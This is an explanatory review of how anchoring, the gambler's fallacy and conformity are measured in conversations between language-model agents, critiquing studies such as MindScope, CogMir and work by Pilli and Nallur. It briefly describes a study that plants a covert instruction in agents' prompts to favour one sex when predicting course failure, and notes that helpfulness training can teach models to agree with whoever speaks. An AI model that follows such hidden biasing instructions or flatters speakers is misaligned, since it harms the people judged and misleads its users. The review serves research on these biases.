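# Anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and conformity in conversations between language-model agents

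## What the biases are and how to tell whether interaction causes them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers increasingly have several models work on one task. For example, one model drafts and another criticises, a panel debates a question and votes, or two models bargain over a price. Developers hope that a group will catch mistakes a single model would miss. Human groups sometimes do this, but sometimes they accept obvious mistakes because they follow the first speaker or the majority. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same habits, so researchers have begun to repeat classic psychology experiments on judgement with groups of models.

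In this field, an *agent* is a language model with a role, a memory of the conversation and a turn to speak or act. A *multi-agent dialogue* is an exchange in which agents read and respond to one another's messages. If five copies of a model answer a question separately and someone then counts their answers, the copies are a group, but they haven't had a dialogue.

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct judgement. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in language models more narrowly, as systematic, reproducible deviations from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. Random error shrinks when many estimates are averaged, but systematic error remains. If the true value is 300 and an agent's estimates scatter evenly around 340, their average will approach 340. Some tasks have no correct answer, such as when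 agents must agree on one of two equally good names for an object. The standard there is that populations should settle on each name equally often, and *collective bias* is a population's tendency to settle on one of them more often than chance would predict.

### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when an earlier number or answer influences a later judgement more than its value as evidence justifies. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

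Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, measured how strongly anchors shift people's estimates. A calibration group first estimated each quantity without an anchor. The experimenters then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that the anchors were comparably extreme across questions. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles with the low anchor and 1,500 miles with the high anchor, compared with 800 miles in the calibration group.

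The usual summary of such data is the *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median estimates are 180 and 340. The estimates differ by 160 and the anchors by 400, so the index is 160/400 = 0.40. An index of 0 means that the anchor did not affect the estimates, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as much as the anchor did. The index is 20/55, or about 0.36, for the wheel-of-fortune experiment and about 0.62 for the Mississippi question. For comparison with models, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a human baseline of about 0.49 from the earlier literature.

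The index can overstate bias in conversations, where another agent's estimate or a seller's opening price usually carries some information and a sensible listener should move towards it a little. Any positive index counts as bias only when the anchor is worthless as evidence, like a number from a wheel of fortune. An experimenter who uses estimates or prices as anchors has to make them plainly arbitrary or say how much movement would have been reasonable.

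### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, even when the events are independent, meaning that earlier results don't affect later ones. In the standard example, from Tversky and Kahneman, most people believe that black is due after a long run of red at roulette. They traced the error to an expectation that even short random sequences should look random. People judge the coin sequence H-T-H-T-T-H more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T, although each has a probability of 1 in 64 with a fair coin.

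Later coin tosses dilute a streak of heads without producing extra tails to offset it. After five heads in a row, a hundred more tosses bring fifty heads and fifty tails on average, so the share of heads falls from 100% to about 52%.

A question that tests for the gambler's fallacy has to establish that the events are independent, because when someone draws cards from a pack without putting them back, a run of red does make black more likely. An agent that states a probability for independent events should state the same one whatever the run. No single bet on the next toss of a fair coin can be wrong, so if the agent bets instead, only a pattern over many bets reveals a bias. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that statistically trained people avoid the fallacy in its elementary form but make similar errors in less transparent problems, so a textbook question about a coin may be a poor guide to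 behaviour elsewhere.

### Conformity

Conformity is changing an answer to match what others have said. Solomon Asch published the classic experiment in 1951 and described it more fully in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated one student among six to eight accomplices and asked everyone in turn which of three lines matched a standard line. On 12 of the 18 trials, the accomplices all named the same wrong line. People matching the lines without pressure erred less than 1% of the time, while the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority went along with it in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of these students never went along with the majority.

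The error rate rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities added little. A single truthful partner cut the errors by three quarters. The basic result seems to have held up. FORRT's *Conformity*, a review from a network that promotes reproducible research, describes a close replication by Franzen and Mader in 2023, with 210 participants, in which people again conformed.

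When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some who had yielded to the majority said they had concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others said they had yielded so as "not to spoil your results". Both gave the same answer, although the latter had not changed their judgement of the lines. An experimenter who reads only an agent's final answers likewise cannot tell whether its judgement has changed.

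An agent sometimes has good reason to adopt its peers' answer. Suppose a question has two options and each agent is right 60% of the time. If one agent favours A and three peers, judging independently, all favour B, the odds are 2.25 to 1 for B, and the lone agent should switch. But copies of one model tend to share their errors, so agreement among three copies is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent agents. Conformity is easiest to call a bias when the agent could answer reliably alone and the majority is plainly wrong.

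### Two meanings of "individually aligned"

Much of the interest in this subject comes from the claim that agents that behave well alone can behave badly together. Writers often say that "aligned" agents form a biased group, and "aligned" has two meanings here.

An "aligned" agent can mean one that shows little or no bias when an experimenter tests it alone. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) bases its claim on agents of this kind. In AI safety, the word commonly means that developers have trained the model to be safe and helpful, and that it passes the relevant safety tests. Neither property implies the other. A model with no safety training might still ignore anchors, and a model that passes every safety test could still be easily swayed by a confident peer. Huang and colleagues point out that training for helpfulness can itself add biases, because methods that reward the answers people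 like can teach a model to agree with whoever is speaking.

Of the two properties, most studies of groups measure at most the lone agent's bias. Their results can therefore provide evidence about whether agents that are unbiased alone stay unbiased in conversation, but little evidence about whether the effects of safety training persist.

An agent that shows no bias when tested alone may still be biased at a rate too low for the test to detect. By the interval that Bose uses, zero biased answers in 160 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. If eleven agents each have that rate and open a conversation with one independent message apiece, at least one of those messages will be biased in about 23% of conversations. A bias that seems to come from interaction may therefore have already been present in the individual agents.

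### A model alone, scripted peers and free-running agents

The simplest design questions a model with no other agents present, and its answers are the *single-agent baseline*. A careful experimenter asks each question twice, once with the trigger (such as an anchor or a run of reds) and once without, and takes the difference as the bias. Huang and colleagues build their whole benchmark on such pairs. This design establishes whether the model has the bias on that task, but even a large effect establishes nothing about groups.

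*Scripted peers* are participants whose messages the experimenter has fixed in advance, like the accomplices in Asch's experiments. Only one agent in the conversation answers freely. Because the experimenter can change the number of dissenters or the order of speaking while holding the rest constant, a difference in the agent's answers is good evidence that the messages caused it. Bose scripted the peers to remove the variation that live ones would bring, and limits the resulting claims to individual agents under controlled social stimuli. This design doesn't show whether live agents would ever produce those messages. If an agent gives in to a unanimous wrong majority 40% of the time, but such a majority forms in only one conversation in a hundred, giving in to it adds less than half a percentage point to the group's error rate.

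With *free-running agents*, all participants generate their own messages. The experimenter can observe what a group does when left to itself, which is what matters to anyone who deploys one, but causes are harder to identify. Each message responds to earlier messages and influences later ones. The agents also often share a model, a prompt and a question, so they might agree without having influenced one another, which makes a transcript that ends in agreement weak evidence of persuasion. To attribute a group's bias to interaction, the experimenter needs a second set of groups that is identical except that the agents cannot read each other's messages.

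In group experiments, researchers can use scripted peers to measure how strong a single influence is, and free-running agents to see how often it occurs and whether later turns correct it.

### Comparing the group with the single agent

Comparing a lone agent's score with the group's score on the same task and scale can show one of four named outcomes. The examples of each use invented values of the anchoring index.

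| Term | Agent alone | Group | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 0.40 | 0.60 | A bias in the single agent is larger in the group |
| Emergence | 0.00 | 0.30 | The group has a bias that the single agent does not show |
| Suppression | 0.40 | 0.15 | The bias is smaller in the group |
| Reversal | 0.40 | −0.10 | The bias changes direction |

These labels describe a difference between two numbers, not its cause. They also depend on whether the group's number is the average of its agents' answers or the group's final decision. The two can differ widely, so a fair comparison requires stating which one is used.

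Researchers do not all use the terms this way. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) has separate measures for emergence, amplification and propagation, which is the spread of a bias across agents. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plant the bias by adding a covert instruction to favour male or female students to the prompts of agents that predict who will fail a course. They compare each run with a clean run that has the same prompts and structure but not the instruction. Their measure adds the drop in the favoured sex's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other's. If the instruction lowered the favoured sex's rate from 30% to 20% and raised the other's from 30% to 35%, the measure would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

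The clean run is a good control because it removes any gap between the sexes that was already in the predictions. But Wu and colleagues call it amplification when instructing several agents to be biased shifts the outcome more than instructing any one of them. That comparison varies the number of biased agents, so it does not isolate what conversation adds to a bias that a lone agent already has.

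### Controls for text, turns and counting

An agent in a conversation has a longer prompt than a lone agent, often by hundreds of words, and a model may answer differently after a long text no matter who wrote it. Researchers can control for this by giving the lone agent a text of equal length or, more strictly, the same content without attributing it to peers. An agent in a debate also answers several times, so the lone agent should get the same number of turns to reconsider. Otherwise, changes that come only from reconsidering will look like social influence.

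The remaining control is a vote among agents that never talk. In the usual form of multi-agent debate, which *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalizes, each agent first answers independently. In each later round, every agent reads its peers' answers from the previous round and updates its own. The result is the majority vote over the last round's answers. (In a *sequential debate*, the agents instead speak in a fixed order, and each sees all earlier messages.) With zero debate rounds, only the vote over the first answers remains. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also treats this vote as an important baseline.

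It matters because counting alone can enlarge a bias. Let each of 11 agents choose option A with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The majority picks A whenever six or more agents do, and the probability of that is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(11−k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 11. The sum is about 0.63. A lean of five points from an even split has become a lean of thirteen, and no agent has read a word from another. With 101 agents the majority picks A about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 agents almost always. An experimenter who compared only the lone agent (55%) with the group (63%) would report amplification, correctly, and would be wrong to credit the dialogue with it.

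Majority voting can also hide a bias, because it favours whichever answer is already more common. If each of 11 independent agents gives a biased answer with probability 0.30, a majority gives it only about 8% of the time.

Choi and colleagues call this the magnifying effect of majority voting and prove a version for any number of options. Their theorem concerns correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a biased answer that is in the lead. The theorem's simple bound applies only to large groups. With two options and a lead of ten percentage points, it requires more than 200 agents, so the effect in a group of eleven has to be calculated exactly. For numerical estimates, the counterpart to the vote is the median of separate estimates. The median reduces scatter, but it leaves a shared pull towards an anchor roughly unchanged instead of magnifying it.

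Dialogue can even weaken the effect of counting votes. Suppose the eleven agents talk and all adopt the answer of one member chosen at random. The group now picks A 55% of the time, the same as a lone agent, so the conversation seems to have had no effect. But that figure is eight points lower than in the silent vote.

Theorists disagree about whether discussion should shift the average answer at all. In the model of Choi and colleagues, each agent holds a weight for every option and adds one to an option's weight whenever a peer names it. If an agent has weights of 6 for A and 4 for B, its belief in A is 0.6. If two peers then each name A with probability 0.6, the agent's new belief will be 8/12, 7/12 or 6/12, and the probability-weighted average of these is again 0.6. Individual groups drift, sometimes a long way, but the expected belief does not change. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning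 via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside a competing analysis by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept and prove that under certain conditions debate beats the initial vote.

The two results rest on different assumptions. The neutral one assumes that agents start from the same beliefs and give every peer's answer the same weight. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones. Unequal influence can also move the average towards a bias, if agents give a biased answer more weight than its rival because it came first, sounds surer or fits a stereotype.

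## The same biases in single questions and in scripted dialogues

The claim that aligned agents become biased together rests partly on *MindScope* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models for cognitive biases first with single questions and then in conversations with other agents. Two of the models showed almost no sign of certain biases when answering the single questions but showed them much more in the conversations. The questions and the conversations differed in several ways at once, so this apparent emergence may have other causes. A later paper also credits the study with findings that do not appear in the *MindScope* text.

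### Single questions

The static part of the MindScope dataset has 5,170 open-ended questions on 72 biases. Xie and colleagues took the biases from Wikipedia's list of biases in decision-making and collected classic examples of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the examples into scenarios, questions and criteria for assessing the answers, and three cognitive scientists reviewed the results. Each scenario was supposed to contain only one bias.

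Twelve models answered the questions, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna. All are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest. GPT-4 had the fewest biases and ChatGLM-6B, a small model trained mainly on Chinese text, had the most. Larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna were generally less biased than smaller ones, with some exceptions. For example, survivorship bias (drawing conclusions from the successes because the failures are no longer visible) was worse in the largest Llama 2 than in the smallest.

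Even GPT-4 had some pronounced biases when it answered alone, including the framing effect, in which rewording the same options changes the choice. It was therefore "individually aligned" only for particular biases.

### Conversations with a Confederate

Xie and colleagues argued that single questions miss biases that develop over a series of decisions, so they also built a dynamic part with scripts for multi-round dialogues in more than 100 scenarios. Each script has three roles. The *Subject* is the agent under test, the *Confederate* tries to induce the bias in it, and the *Moderator* answers the Subject's questions neutrally and asks impartial ones. Psychologists outlined the scenarios, GPT-4 expanded the outlines into scripts, and psychologists adjusted each script by hand.

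Unlike Asch's accomplices, the Confederate is a language model given instructions, so its wording can change from one run to the next. The design therefore falls somewhere between scripted peers and agents that talk freely.

A framework called RuleGen controls who speaks to whom. A script is a series of rules, and each rule specifies the sender, the receiver, the mode of transmission, the purpose of the message and its content. A message can go to one agent, several or all, and an agent can also receive information from the system. In a scenario about sunk costs, for instance, a rule might have the Confederate privately remind the Subject how much money the team has already spent. An interpreter turns the purpose and content into a request to the sender, collects the sender's reply and delivers it to the receivers.

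The agents in these roles are more elaborate than a model that answers one question. Each has a name, an identity, a task and a background story. It keeps the most recent rounds in short-term memory and stores summaries of older ones in long-term memory. It also plans before it replies and reflects on its earlier behaviour. Separate system agents check every reply and tell the speaker to correct any that departs from the script or from the purpose of the exchange.

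Xie and colleagues ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through these dialogues and singled out three biases:

- The *sunk cost fallacy* is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it.
- The *planning fallacy* is underestimating how long a task will take.
- *Unit bias* is treating one unit of something, such as a whole portion of food, as the right amount.

Both models showed almost no anchoring, gambler's fallacy or conformity in the single questions, but all three were "significantly more pronounced" in the dialogues. The evidence is a pair of heatmaps on a scale from 0 to 1. The accompanying text gives no percentages, number of dialogues per bias or statistical test, so it's hard to judge how large or certain the difference is.

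It's also hard to judge how general the contrast is. Xie and colleagues write in one passage that psychologists selected ten biases for the dialogues and in another that they tested twelve, and both numbers remain in the version published at the 2024 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Their discussion of the results covers only three. If they chose those three because they showed the sharpest contrast, the average effect of the dialogues may be much smaller.

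### Can the judge assess a dialogue?

GPT-4 also judged whether each answer was biased. For the single questions, it received the scenario, the assessment criteria and the name and description of the bias. To check its verdicts, Xie and colleagues had three psychology students annotate 10% of the static data for each bias. GPT-4 agreed with them on 88.08% of these items.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

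kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.72, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58% of the items. This is conventionally considered substantial agreement. GPT-4's judgments were more consistent with each other over three repetitions, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.95, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

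All of the annotated items came from the static part, and Xie and colleagues describe no such check for the dialogues. This is a serious gap because the main result depends on comparing the judge's verdicts on the two parts. The near-zero rates for the three biases suggest that the judge raised few false alarms on those single questions, but they are little evidence of its accuracy on a long transcript in which the Confederate repeatedly voices the fallacy and the judge has to decide whether the Subject shares it.

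A long transcript also gives the Subject more opportunities to say something biased. Suppose each of its turns has a 5% chance of containing a biased remark, and the judge counts a dialogue as biased if it contains at least one. If the turns are independent, the judge would count about 40% of ten-turn dialogues as biased (1 − 0.95^10), even though the Subject is no more biased in any one turn than in a single question. Scoring only the Subject's final decision in both settings would avoid this.

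A separate test in the same paper shows how much GPT-4's reliability depended on its instructions. When it had to identify for itself which bias a text contained, if any, it was right on only 34.43% of 301 expert-annotated items. On the items without a bias, it was right 33.18% of the time, so it reported a nonexistent bias in about two thirds of them. This task is harder than judging a dialogue for one named bias, so the error rate doesn't carry over to such judgments. But this result makes it risky to assume that a judge validated on one format will work on another.

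### How the result reached later papers

Chergui, Catalan Cid and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, study agents that manage a mobile network. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, they summarise MindScope as showing that biases "such as the gambler's fallacy or anchoring effects" can surface between agents "even when individual models are aligned". MindScope supports only part of this claim.

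MindScope's main text never mentions the gambler's fallacy, and it mentions anchoring only once, in the introduction, as an example of a bias that could lead to bad medical advice. It reports no dialogue result for either bias, so it is not evidence that conversation produces them. Chergui and colleagues also describe the 72 biases as the subject of the multi-agent dialogues, but the single questions covered those 72, and the dialogues covered ten or twelve.

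"Aligned" here can only mean that Xie and colleagues found almost no sunk cost fallacy, planning fallacy or unit bias in two models' answers to single questions. They did not select the models by any safety test.

MindScope uses retrieval of background knowledge, structured debate and a decision module trained by reinforcement learning to detect biases. In a debate, for example, one agent argues that a text shows the framing effect, another argues for a different bias, and referees score the debate. The system raised accuracy on the 301 items from 34.43% to 69.53%. Chergui and colleagues also describe these components as promising ways of reducing the biases, but the system only classifies existing texts and does not make any agent less biased.

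In the network experiments of Chergui and colleagues, one agent tries to save energy, another tries to reduce delays, and the two negotiate over bandwidth and processor speed. Both can consult a shared memory of past negotiations. A memory designed to counter several biases, such as favouring recent or successful cases, cut the number of unresolved negotiations by a factor of 4.5 compared with no memory and 3.5 compared with an ordinary one. Because the experiments compare memory designs, they also do not establish whether either agent would have been unbiased alone.

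### What else changed between the question and the dialogue

Even if the judge was right that GPT-4 committed the sunk cost fallacy more often in the dialogues than in the single questions, any of several differences between the two could have caused this. The dialogues had multiple turns, other speakers and pressure from the Confederate. The Subject also had a character to play, a memory, and instructions to plan and reflect.

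Xie and colleagues ran an investment scenario twice, once giving the character an aggressive decision-making style and once a conservative one. The sunk cost effect appeared only with the aggressive style, which suggests that the character may influence the bias. Two runs are too few to rule out chance, but if the result is real, someone could produce or remove the bias by rewriting the character without changing the Confederate.

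The system agents are another possible cause. Xie and colleagues describe them as correcting the role-playing agents in general, which would include the Subject. In a script designed to bring out the sunk cost fallacy, a correction that returns the Subject to the scenario's purpose could push it towards the biased choice. It would be safer to let the system agents correct the Confederate and the Moderator but not the Subject.

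Some of what a Confederate says may also be legitimate evidence. For example, a claim that a project is nearly finished is relevant to whether it should continue, although the money already spent on it is not. Scripts have to exclude such claims, or the judge will count justified persuasion as bias.

An experimenter could separate most of these causes by presenting one sunk-cost scenario in four versions, with the same character, memory and instructions in each:

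| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| All the facts in one prompt, followed by the decision | Nothing (the single-agent baseline) |
| The same facts over several turns with a neutral Moderator | Turns |
| The same turns, plus the arguments for continuing as an unsigned note | The content of the arguments |
| The same arguments as messages from a Confederate | Another speaker |

If the bias first appeared in the second version, conversation without pressure would be enough to produce it. If it first appeared in the third, the arguments would be the cause, regardless of who made them. Only a rise between the third and fourth versions would show that the presence of another agent itself matters. MindScope compares rough equivalents of the first and fourth versions, but it also changes the scenarios and the character.

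### What dialogue alone changes

A more recent study, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), comes closer to testing dialogue without social pressure. It examined *status quo bias*, the tendency to keep an existing arrangement because it is the existing one. This bias resembles the sunk cost fallacy in that both favour carrying on, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

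Pilli and Nallur first had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make one unrelated decision. Some had a simple dialogue, with yes-or-no questions on topics such as their taste in music. Others had a complex one, in which they had to compare artists whose fees and ratings were defined relative to one another, and remember the details. The decision was about a safety budget, an investment or a job at one of two colleges. For some participants one option was the status quo, for some it was the other, and for the rest neither was.

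The models then took the same test. Each agent received a participant's demographic details and the transcript up to the decision, and had to answer as that participant. No other agent argued for either option, so a change in the agent's bias after a more complex dialogue would come from the earlier text and not from persuasion.

The results are in Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

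h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

It is 0 when the proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 100% and the other 0%. The first number in each table cell is for the simple dialogue and the second is for the complex one. GPT-4.1 received either a minimal instruction, that it was a participant in a study, or an explicit instruction to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases.

| Decision | People | GPT-4.1, minimal instruction | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
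|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78, 0.79 | 1.50, 0.89 | 2.78, 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.01 | 2.77, 2.76 |
| College job | 0.46, 0.58 | 2.78, 2.77 | 2.19, 2.63 |

Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against the idea that conversation brings out a hidden bias. With the minimal instruction, GPT-4.1's score in the more demanding dialogue was roughly unchanged in two scenarios and lower in the third. Pilli and Nallur also gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it only the decision, without the dialogue, the demographic details or the instruction to act as a participant. Both still gave biased answers, which suggests that the bias was present before any conversation.

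However, the human figures don't measure the bias they are meant to measure. In the investment scenario after a simple dialogue, 43 of 58 people (74%) chose the moderate-risk investment when it was the status quo, and 12 of 54 (22%) chose it when the other investment was the status quo. This difference is a strong status quo effect, with an h of about 1.09, but Pilli and Nallur report about 0.09 and conclude that there was no effect.

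Their figure matches a different comparison, between the share of people who kept the moderate-risk investment they already had (74%) and the share who kept the high-risk one they already had (78%). The same comparison reproduces all six human values in the table to within 0.02. It measures whether people are more reluctant to leave one option than the other. If everyone kept whatever they had, status quo bias would be complete, but this h would be zero.

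When recalculated from the published counts in the conventional way, the human effects for the budget scenario are 0.83 after the simple dialogue and 0.71 after the complex one. The corresponding effects are 1.09 and 1.26 for the investment, and 0.35 and 0.30 for the college job. People showed the bias in all three scenarios. The complex dialogue had no consistent influence on it, as Pilli and Nallur also concluded.

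The models' figures are harder to correct because the main text gives their effect sizes without the underlying choices. An agent that always picks the more prestigious college, whichever job it already has, has no status quo bias. But it stays every time at one college and never at the other, so comparing staying rates would give it a score near the maximum. GPT-4.1's score of 2.78 for the college job could mean that it always picked the more prestigious college or that it always kept the job it had. The scores of the agents told to be biased fit the conventional measure better, since an agent that always stayed would score zero on the comparison of staying rates. Neither the bias on the bare decision nor the drop in the budget scenario is established until someone recalculates the models' scores from their choices.

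In another check, which does not depend on h, Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies in the transcripts with random text. The models predicted individual decisions only slightly less well, so a participant's earlier replies had little influence on the choice the model predicted for them.

The same researchers found a different pattern in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), which tested 1,648 people on six decisions, three on framing and three on the status quo. More complex dialogue increased some of the biases in people, and the models' predictions reproduced the increase. Earlier conversation can therefore affect the models' answers. But in both studies the models had to answer as particular people would, so a larger effect after a demanding dialogue may be a correct prediction about tired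 people rather than a bias in the model's own judgement.

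## The gambler's fallacy in models and in groups of agents

MindScope has no dialogue result for the gambler's fallacy, so the claim that this bias emerges between agents needs other evidence. Several researchers have looked for the fallacy in language models, but they tested each model alone. Their results can help establish a single-agent baseline but can't show what effect conversation has. Even the baseline is uncertain, because the best-known test may count the wrong choice as the fallacy.

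### What a valid test needs

The agent has to be sure that the events are independent. Stating in the prompt that a coin is fair may not be enough, because a long run of the same result is evidence against that statement. For example, an agent might think there is a 1% chance that the coin always lands heads and a 99% chance that it is fair. After ten heads in a row, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the coin always lands heads (1/99 × 2^10), so the agent is right to bet on heads, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts a bet on tails. Describing the random number generator and using shorter runs both reduce this problem.

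The agent also has to answer after a run and after a mixed history of the same length. If it bets on tails 80% of the time after a run of heads and 75% of the time after a mixed history, the run accounts for only five percentage points. Models can have very strong preferences before they see any history. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models to flip a single coin. Meta's Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 trials except at the highest temperature, the setting at which a model's choice of words is most random. If Llama 3 answered heads after a run of tails, that alone would not be evidence of the fallacy.

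Finally, the test has to distinguish a harmless bet on tails from a false belief that tails is due. An experimenter can ask the agent for the probability of tails or pay slightly less for a correct bet on tails. If a correct bet pays $1.00 on heads and $0.95 on tails, an agent maximising its expected winnings should choose tails only if it thinks the probability of tails is above 51.3% (1 ÷ 1.95).

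A run of losses is also different from a run of results. In a game where one of two options wins each round, an agent that has bet on B four times and lost has seen A win four times. The classic fallacy would make it think that B is due, so it would stay with B. A more general feeling that its luck must change would raise its estimate of winning but wouldn't favour either option. Different histories can separate the two beliefs:

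| Agent's bets | Winning options | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| B B B B | A A A A | Losses and results |
| A B B A | B A A B | Losses only |
| A B B A | A A A A | Results only |
| A B B A | A A B B | Neither |

A preference for B after the history in the third row would suggest the classic fallacy, provided the preference is stronger than after the history in the fourth row. For the history in the second row, the useful measure is the agent's stated chance of winning the next bet. If that exceeds 50%, the agent is treating a win as due even though neither option has had a run.

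### CogMir's question about a losing streak

In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a question of this kind to seven models from 2023 and 2024. Their framework, CogMir, adapts social-science experiments to language-model agents and covers seven biases. It can broadcast a message to many participants or pass it from one to the next. The "humans" in its experiments are simulated and give fixed answers that the researchers wrote in advance.

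Instead of this setup, the gambler's fallacy test used a prompt that described a multiple-choice question with a random answer, A or B, each with a 50% probability. The model had already chosen B a certain number of times and been wrong every time. It had to choose again and explain its choice in ten words. Liu and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 as biased in 93.3% of trials and the other six models (GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two from Mistral) in none.

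According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 showed the fallacy when it favored switching to A to improve its odds. But in this history, shown in the first row of the table, B had always been wrong and A had therefore always been right. A gambler who thought that results must even out would have stayed with B. Switching to A looks more like a bet that the streak will continue.

GPT-3.5 may still have made a mistake, because switching could not improve its odds if the answers were independent. CogMir defines the fallacy broadly, as any belief that past events influence future ones in a random process, so the explanation was biased by that definition. The usual definition is narrower, and under it the 93.3% may measure the opposite bias.

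The prompt's wording could also make switching answers reasonable. It refers to "the question" in the singular, so a model could think it was making repeated attempts at one question with a fixed answer. In that case, B has already failed and A must be right. The prompt describes the answer as random, which is evidence against this reading, but it doesn't specify that a new answer is drawn each time.

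The zeros are also hard to interpret. If the score counted switches, the other six models must have chosen B every time, although a model with no preference would choose A about half the time. Liu and colleagues don't give the scoring rule for this test, but they report that these models correctly recognised the choices as independent, which suggests that the explanations influenced the scoring. They don't compare the losing streak with a history without a streak, so a model's ordinary preference for A or B could have affected the result.

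They also don't give the number of trials for this test. By the interval that Bose uses, zero biased answers in 30 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.4%. A group of ten agents could include a biased one quite often at a rate of 11% but only rarely at 0.4%.

The score isn't evidence that the bias emerges in dialogue, because each trial consisted of one call to one model, in one round. Liu and colleagues considered a survey question sufficient to test this bias. The result doesn't come from the parts of CogMir that place a model among simulated participants or pass a story along a chain of agents.

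### Coin tosses that models write themselves

Another way to look for the fallacy is to ask a model to write a sequence of coin tosses. People who do this tend to switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. A model with the same tendency is more likely to write tails after several heads, which matches the gambler's mistaken belief that tails is due.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models to simulate a coin with a stated probability of tails. They collected 200 sequences per model at each of 13 probabilities and analysed the first 50 tosses of each sequence. In 50 tosses of a fair coin, the longest run averages about six tosses. An early GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, avoided long runs at every probability. GPT-4 avoided them less strongly, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo,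 had no clear bias against them.

To describe the pattern, Bigelow and colleagues used a simple model with a short memory. It calculates the chance that the next toss is tails from the target probability p and the share of tails in the last five tosses:

chance of tails = 2p − share of tails in the last five tosses

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. For a fair coin (p = 0.5), the chance of tails is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if four of the last five tosses were tails, and zero if all five were. This rule matched the sequences from text-davinci-003 better than independent tosses did, but the language model repeated some long sequences more often than the rule predicts.

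Van Koevering and Kleinberg found excessive switching in a wider range of models. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to flip 20 coins, and examined overlapping stretches of eight tosses. Eight fair tosses contain 3.5 switches on average, because each of the seven neighbouring pairs has a 50% chance of differing. Most of the models averaged around five switches even at high temperatures, so they switched about 71% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for people. GPT-3.5 was again a partial exception, producing some long runs that were rare in the other models.

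The two kinds of test therefore point in opposite directions for the two OpenAI models that all three studies included:

| Model | CogMir's losing-streak question | Tosses in Bigelow and colleagues | Tosses in Van Koevering and Kleinberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Scored as biased in 93.3% of trials | No clear avoidance of long runs | Some long runs |
| GPT-4 | Scored as biased in 0% | Avoids long runs | Switches too often |

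Different versions of the models may explain some of this disagreement. The disagreement would also be less surprising if CogMir's score for GPT-3.5 reflects a tendency to follow streaks. Bigelow and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's sequences ended up repeating tails when the stated probability of tails was above 50%.

But a model that treats coin tosses as independent can still write too few runs if it produces a sequence that looks typical of what people call random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that Llama 3 switched between heads and tails about 65% of the time when it wrote its results with spaces between the letters. Without spaces, the rate fell to 38%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the habit depends partly on how the model writes out the results, since a stable belief about coins should not reverse when the spaces are removed.

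The habit doesn't seem to come from copying examples. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents from Wikipedia and another 500,000 from C4, a large collection of web text, and found no sequences of ten or more tosses. The switching also appeared when they asked models for random steps to the left or right, and it was strongest when the models had to assign patients to a treatment or a control group. Llama 3.1 switched between the two groups up to 80% of the time. A doctor who knew the previous patient's group could then guess the next one's, which a clinical trial is supposed to prevent.

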